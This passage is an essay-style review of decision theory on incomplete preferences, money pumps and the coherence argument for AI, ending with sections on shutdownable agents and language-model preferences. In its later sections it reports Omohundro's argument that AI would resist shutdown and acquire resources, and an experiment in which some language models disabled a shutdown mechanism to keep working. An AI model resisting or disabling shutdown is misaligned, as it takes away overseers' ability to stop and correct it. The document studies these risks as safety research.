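Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) contains a more exact rule that handles both the first offer and chance events. Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for agents with incomplete preferences that Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent following Strong Maximality first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than some other option, then any option it finds exactly as good as one it has eliminated.

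Petersen applies this to plans and adds a condition about the past. The resulting rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan if it is strongly maximal among the plans still open to the agent and no other such plan was better at an earlier point. The added condition only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent can plan to end up with A, A⁻, A⁼, B or B⁻. It eliminates A⁻ and A⁼ because A is better, and B⁻ because B is better. This leaves A and B, the free apple and the free orange, so it refuses to pay at the first offer even if it expects to take the orange. In the coin-toss case, it compares the $50 with the whole gamble. If it takes the gamble and loses, it can still choose the $10 despite having turned down the $50, because its plan was acceptable as a whole.

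Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This is more than Gustafsson asks for, since he doesn't treat a missed gain as a sign of irrationality. Petersen proves that the rule makes agents invulnerable in finite series of choices, under different conditions for different kinds of agent:

| How the agent chooses | Without chance events | With chance events |
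|---|---|---|
| Picks the best plan now, without predicting whether it will keep to it | Invulnerable | Invulnerable if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Uses backward induction | Invulnerable | Invulnerable without that restriction |

Both results assume that the agent's preferences stay the same over time and are strongly acyclic, but not that they are transitive. Strong acyclicity is the requirement that Gustafsson's arguments still support without completeness. For chance events, Petersen also assumes that the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities, so the results don't extend to an agent with Allais preferences. Petersen's website lists another paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

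The proofs don't refute Gustafsson, because Petersen counts a pump as forcing only if the agent's preferences compel it to take the loss, while Gustafsson also counts a step as forced if the rule of precaution requires it. Petersen's agent rejects that rule, and it needs the condition about the past to do well, since Petersen shows that an agent using backward induction with Strong Maximality alone can still miss out. Whether an agent may count past options is still disputed, but the proofs show how much it can gain if it may.

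### Does the agent come to act as if its preferences were complete?

Once the agent has turned down the apple for the orange, it will always choose the orange over the one-cent apple. It acts as if it preferred the orange, though it doesn't. If this happened often enough, the agent might become indistinguishable from one with complete preferences.

Thornley accepts that this could happen, and says the agent's preferences become complete for practical purposes once it has turned down, for every pair of options with a gap between them, something it strictly prefers to one of the two. That could take a very long time or never happen. For example, turning down a plain apple settles the choice between the orange and the apple that costs a cent, but not the choice between the orange and an apple that comes with an extra cent.

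Some readers of Thornley's post reply that decision theory is only about outward behaviour, so an agent that makes up its mind as it goes along and then stays consistent already has complete preferences in the only sense that matters. Thornley answers that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is losing anything. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. We can't predict that it will stop without saying what it cares about.

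An observer can detect a preferential gap from an agent's choices. Suppose the agent prefers an apple with a dollar to an apple alone. It picks the apple over an orange, later swaps the apple for the orange, and then refuses to swap the orange for an apple with a dollar. If it were indifferent between the two fruits, it would have accepted the last swap to gain the dollar. All three choices are consistent with Thornley's policy.

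Petersen discusses the same worry as "trammelling", in which repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent may choose from. Petersen argues that when the agent knows what choices lie ahead, we should distinguish between the options it may choose and the one it actually chooses. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either. If it heads for the hay, anyone can predict after a few steps where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along.

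In a comment, Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For many purposes, he argued, its actual behaviour is what matters. Petersen replied that no complete ranking would predict the agent's choices across different situations. Suppose A is an apple and a plus sign marks a small bonus. Offered A, A⁺ or B, the agent may take A⁺ or B. An observer might conclude that it is indifferent between them, and so predict that it would always take B⁺ if offered A⁺, B or B⁺, but it might take A⁺ instead.

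I think both are right about different things. A single course of action nearly always fits some complete ranking, but the agent's dispositions across many situations may not fit any.

Foresight can also make the agent consistently swap one option for another when it prefers neither. If it can keep the apple, or swap it for an orange and later swap the orange for A⁺, Petersen's rule excludes keeping the plain apple, because the agent would then miss a sure gain. So the agent always makes the first swap, and someone who saw only that swap would think it preferred oranges.

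Petersen gives both proofs and an argument for the case where the agent doesn't foresee some of its later choices. If the unforeseen choices involve no new outcomes, the agent can still choose any option that was permissible at the start. If new outcomes appear, some gaps in the agent's preferences may close in practice, but not all. Petersen divides outcomes into classes, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none from different classes, and shows that at least one option from each class always remains open.

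These proofs leave out chance events, and the guarantee for new outcomes also requires that outcomes divide into classes, so that two outcomes are comparable exactly when they are in the same class. Many ordinary cases of incomparability don't meet this condition. Someone who can't choose between an apple and an orange would probably take an orange with $1,000 over either. The orange with $1,000 is then comparable to both fruits, so all three would have to be in one class, but the apple and the plain orange aren't comparable to each other. The guarantee therefore applies only when no bonus added to one of two incomparable options would make it preferable to the other.

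### Objections that don't need a money pump

Some philosophers question incomplete preferences without appealing to a series of offers. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets an apple and which gets an orange, and someone then adds a cent to the left box. The agent doesn't know which fruit is where. The left box offers the same chance of each fruit as the right box, plus a cent, so it seems that the agent should prefer it. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the actual contents of the two boxes, so it also seems free to take the right one.

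*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, which Gustafsson co-wrote, defends preferring the better chances in such cases. This is advice on how to choose with incomplete preferences, and doesn't show that they are irrational. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) presents another puzzle about uncertainty, asks whether it shows that rationality requires completeness, and develops a theory of choice for agents with incomplete preferences. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* goes further and argues against incompleteness itself.

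If an argument of this kind succeeds, Thornley's policy is no defence, because the fault would lie in how the agent ranks gambles, before it has turned anything down. Gustafsson would also have the completeness he needs to argue for transitivity, strong independence and continuity without relying on the rule of precaution, but only as a requirement of rationality. An agent could violate that requirement even if no exploiter could make it pay for something it already had.

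## Do money pumps show that advanced AI will maximize expected utility?

Writers on AI began using money pumps to predict how machines would behave about fifteen years before Gustafsson's book came out. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
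2. Advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility.

Many who make the argument add that such an AI would probably gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever its goals. With that addition, a technical claim about preferences became part of the case that AI is dangerous.

Steve Omohundro, who ran an AI company, gave an early version of this argument in a conference talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro 2007). He conceded that an AI with a complicated history may not obey anyone's list of axioms, so he thought it more convincing to show that violating them leaves the AI worse off. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Omohundro said that evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations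 where they come up, and gave the example of a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. He argued that a self-improving AI would instead find and remove its weaknesses in advance, and so end up maximizing expected utility. It would then try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve that way. He thought even a chess program would resist shutdown, since it can't win games once it is off.

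In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he buys a $1 million transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives for less money. If no such improvement is available, some price per life roughly fits all his choices, even if he has never thought of one. Yudkowsky held that many results of this kind point to expected utility as the default description of a machine that humans can't catch wasting anything. He also allowed that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and that his examples argued informally for theorems without proving them.

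The administrator can rank any two numbers of lives, so his preferences are already complete. Yudkowsky's other main example, a woman who trades several kinds of fruit and wants more of each, doesn't assume complete preferences. If no set of relative values fits her trades, she could have had more of at least one kind of fruit without having less of any other. To avoid this, she only needs the trades she actually makes to fit some set of values, and that set might have been different if she had faced other offers.

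Some of these early pumps also fail against an agent with foresight. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais case, the agent pays a penny to switch to the riskier gamble and, after a coin toss, another penny to switch back. An agent that foresaw the second payment would not make the first. Gustafsson's pumps don't have this weakness, which is why later writers, including those who reject the first premise, treat his book as the best support for it.

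### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved the first premise. The most frequently cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms. The theorem does not cover what happens to an agent that violates them.

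The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. According to the theorem, a policy for choosing actions in response to observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent already has complete and transitive preferences over what it gets in each circumstance, so it can't show that an agent needs such preferences.

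The paper behind Omohundro's talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), does try to derive expected utility from the absence of weaknesses. Thornley objects that it overlooks completeness and continuity, and that because it overlooks completeness, it wrongly treats a ban on cyclic preferences as equivalent to transitivity.

Yudkowsky answered on the forum LessWrong that the missing parts are easy to supply. He argued that a pump against cycles gives transitivity. For completeness, he argued that if an agent doesn't rank two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a pump, and the agent has no reason to object. Thornley replied that the first argument rules out only cycles, and that an agent can avoid the second kind of pump by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of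 a powerful agent that is incoherent but undominated. He noted that even a rock is undominated, because it wants nothing, and that an agent is dominated if it passes up free money as well as if it loses money. Petersen's proofs largely meet this demand, since they cover missed gains as well as losses, and his agents can have any number of strict preferences.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Thornley's use of the word "theorem". He wrote in a comment that every theorem has conditions, and he gave a small theorem of his own. It concerns an agent that has a price, positive or negative, for switching from any possible world to any other, and that never pays a positive total for a round trip. If this agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it would have to be paid to go from 3 back to 1, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Shah noted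 that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

The two ended up agreeing that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake by leaving out the conditions. Part of this dispute is about what to call a coherence theorem. Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* also applies the term to results that only turn one set of properties into a mathematical structure, which would include von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But Thornley's correction matters whatever the theorems are called, because a reader who saw only the version without the conditions would have thought that completeness was a result when it was an assumption.

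### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah thinks the larger gap is between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. He argued in 2018 that the first doesn't imply the second, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his case to the premises that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to all others. So we can't tell whether an agent will seek power just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

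Shah's claim is compatible with Thornley's claim that agents with incomplete preferences can't be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley takes the agent's preferences between particular outcomes as given, while Shah considers an observer who sees only behaviour and may describe the outcomes in any way. Together, the two claims create a problem for the coherence argument. If an outcome can include the AI's whole history of actions, any behaviour can be described as maximizing expected utility, so the conclusion predicts nothing. If outcomes include only things like money or the final state of the world, the conclusion is informative, but someone has to show that the AI cares about nothing else.

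Gustafsson's limit on how finely to divide outcomes depends on what an agent can rationally care about. A forecaster can't use that limit, because an AI's behaviour will depend on what it actually cares about, which may include things it would be irrational to care about.

Shah accepts that there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but says they don't come from coherence arguments. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, counters that these arguments do imply some pressure toward goal-directedness.

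### From a requirement to a prediction

Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires all four axioms, it doesn't follow that any AI will satisfy them. To show that violating an axiom is irrational, he needs only one possible situation in which preferences that violate it lead to a loss. He doesn't aim to show that satisfying the axioms is useful. Predicting whether an AI will satisfy them requires knowing how often such situations come up, how much the AI would lose in them, and what would change its preferences as a result. Gustafsson says he sees no reason to treat artificial agents differently, but that doesn't explain what would change their preferences.

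A prediction about AI can drop one of Gustafsson's assumptions, that the agent knows all the offers in advance. An AI that loses money through ignorance has still lost it, and its developers may train the weakness away. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a cent to upgrade to B and another to upgrade to A. If it had known about the later offers, it would have taken A at the start. Thornley conceded in discussion that cases like this may give some reason to expect AI to have transitive preferences. They give much less reason to expect complete preferences, because an agent with gaps can avoid the loss by remembering what it has turned down, provided its strict preferences are transitive.

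The philosopher Adam Bales examines the likely causes in most detail in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). In his reconstruction, the case for the second premise is that people will put enormous effort into making AI competent, the market will select the most capable systems, and AI will help to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all three will work against exploitability.

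Bales doubts that they will remove it entirely. An AI with exploitable preferences loses nothing if no one exploits them. To run a money pump, someone must know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them, and control the goods that the pump requires. Someone in that position usually has easier ways to profit. Fraudsters use false information and investors use better knowledge of the market, and both methods work just as well against an agent that maximizes expected utility.

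Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks. The effort it takes could instead go into making the AI better at something else, such as understanding finance, and choosing exactly as expected utility theory requires is computationally intractable unless the agent describes the world coarsely. Suppose also that an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its own successor. A successor without the cycle must lack one of these preferences, so it might pay to get A instead of C, which the first AI would consider a change for the worse. This weakens Omohundro's view that an AI would willingly repair itself, though an AI that kept going around the cycle would have a reason to give up one of its preferences.

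He also points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles, and that they survive in competitive markets. This is suggestive at best, since a board votes because its members disagree, and a single AI may have no such reason to put up with cycles.

Bales concludes that the pressure on AI should push it only partly toward maximizing expected utility, mostly in situations that it often meets and in which someone might exploit it. Some defenders of the coherence argument say they meant something close to this. One commenter under Thornley's post described the standard prediction as being that AI will be coherent enough that we can't count on its incoherence to let us shut it down. Thornley grants that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, may well get something close to an expected utility maximizer. But he denies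 that money pumps will turn an agent into one if it doesn't start out that way.

Continuity is a separate problem for the first premise, because nobody has a true money pump for that axiom. Bales imagines an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering. It would pay a fixed sum to reduce the risk of this by any amount, however small. But a swindler who offered it infinite value for £100 would probably fail, because the AI would compare the offer with all the other ways it could use £100 for the same purpose. So the AI may face little pressure to change.

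*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, and that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

### Would an AI complete its own preferences?

An agent with gaps in its preferences might avoid every loss and still gain by closing them. Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences as harmless, but Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, persuaded him otherwise. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the argument with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and rank the toppings as follows.

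| | Worst | Fourth | Third | Second | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Sausage |
| David | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |

John and David receive a few random offers to change their pizza, and either can veto a change. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. So they refuse to switch from mushroom to anchovy, which John would veto, or from anchovy to pepperoni, which David would veto.

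Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract under which John gives up his veto on the first change with some probability, and David gives up his on the second with some other probability. They choose the probabilities so that their overall chance of anchovy stays the same. The contract then only moves some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third, and that agents would therefore keep filling the gaps in their preferences until a utility function described them.

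The gain depends on how John and David trade. They never swap between options that they don't rank against each other, a policy Thornley had already shown can miss a sure gain. An agent that follows Petersen's rule can trade mushroom for anchovy and later anchovy for pepperoni. Petersen has replied that, given the proofs of invulnerability, no other sequence of actions could predictably make such an agent better off by its own preferences, so it has no reason to bind itself.

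This answers the argument when the agent knows what offers may come and plans for them. It doesn't cover an AI that settles each choice as it arises, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process might complete such a system's preferences from outside. This seems more likely to complete them than a contract does, but it depends on which behaviour the training rewards. Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list problems with it. For example, their traders ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and they may not both want the contract if they disagree about which offers are likely.

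### Gaps as a safety measure

Wentworth and Lorell were responding to a proposal by Thornley that works only if gaps in an agent's preferences last. Thornley wants AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and is otherwise useful. He has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and one with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. He has also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. An agent indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one would not try to control the button, but making the late shutdown slightly more rewarding would give it a reason to resist the early one.

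In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. The agent would have ordinary preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time. It would have no preference between those that end at different times, and a small bonus for lasting longer would not create one. If the coherence argument worked for completeness, we could expect an advanced AI to lose this incompleteness, and perhaps its willingness to shut down as well.

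Thornley and four co-authors tested part of the idea in 2024, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Each agent played the same grid many times in a row. The researchers scored each run by dividing the value of the coins the agent collected by the most it could have collected before a shutdown at that time, and they lowered the score if the agent had often chosen that shutdown time before. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose between early and late shutdown roughly at random.

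Random choice alone is consistent with either indifference or a preferential gap. To tell them apart, one has to add coins to the longer route and see whether the agent still chooses at random. The scoring encourages random choice even then, because an agent that collects every coin available gets the same score on a rich route as on a poor one. But an observer could also describe the agents as maximizing their total score over the whole series, since the scoring rewards varying the shutdown time. The experiment shows that training can produce the behaviour Thornley wants in a very simple agent, but it can't show whether a more capable agent would keep that behaviour if it had a chance to change itself.

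*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving up continuity for the same purpose. The AI would treat obeying a shutdown instruction as infinitely more important than its task, so no benefit to the task could outweigh it. No ordinary money pump works against this design. The paper cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models had to work through three tasks after a warning that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to continue. So the danger that Omohundro described can arise even in an AI without perfectly coherent preferences.

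### Do language models have complete preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for utility functions in existing language models. They repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models answered more decisively and consistently. Among the largest, the chance of cyclic preferences over a random set of three outcomes was below 1%.

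This is good evidence against the idea that cyclic preferences are common in capable models. It is weaker evidence about completeness, because the models had to pick one of the two outcomes. A model with a gap in its preferences between them might pick by a habit that looks like a preference. If its answers varied instead, a fitted utility function would give the two outcomes similar utilities, as if the model were nearly indifferent between them.

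Forced choices cause the same problem with people. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an AI that learns from her choices, since she may answer differently on different days. Developers commonly train language models on this kind of forced comparison, so the people making the choices can't report that they are unable to compare the options.

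A better test would find pairs of outcomes where a model's answers are evenly split, then slightly improve one outcome in each pair. If the answers stayed split, even though the model reliably picked the improved outcome over the original, that would suggest a gap in its preferences.
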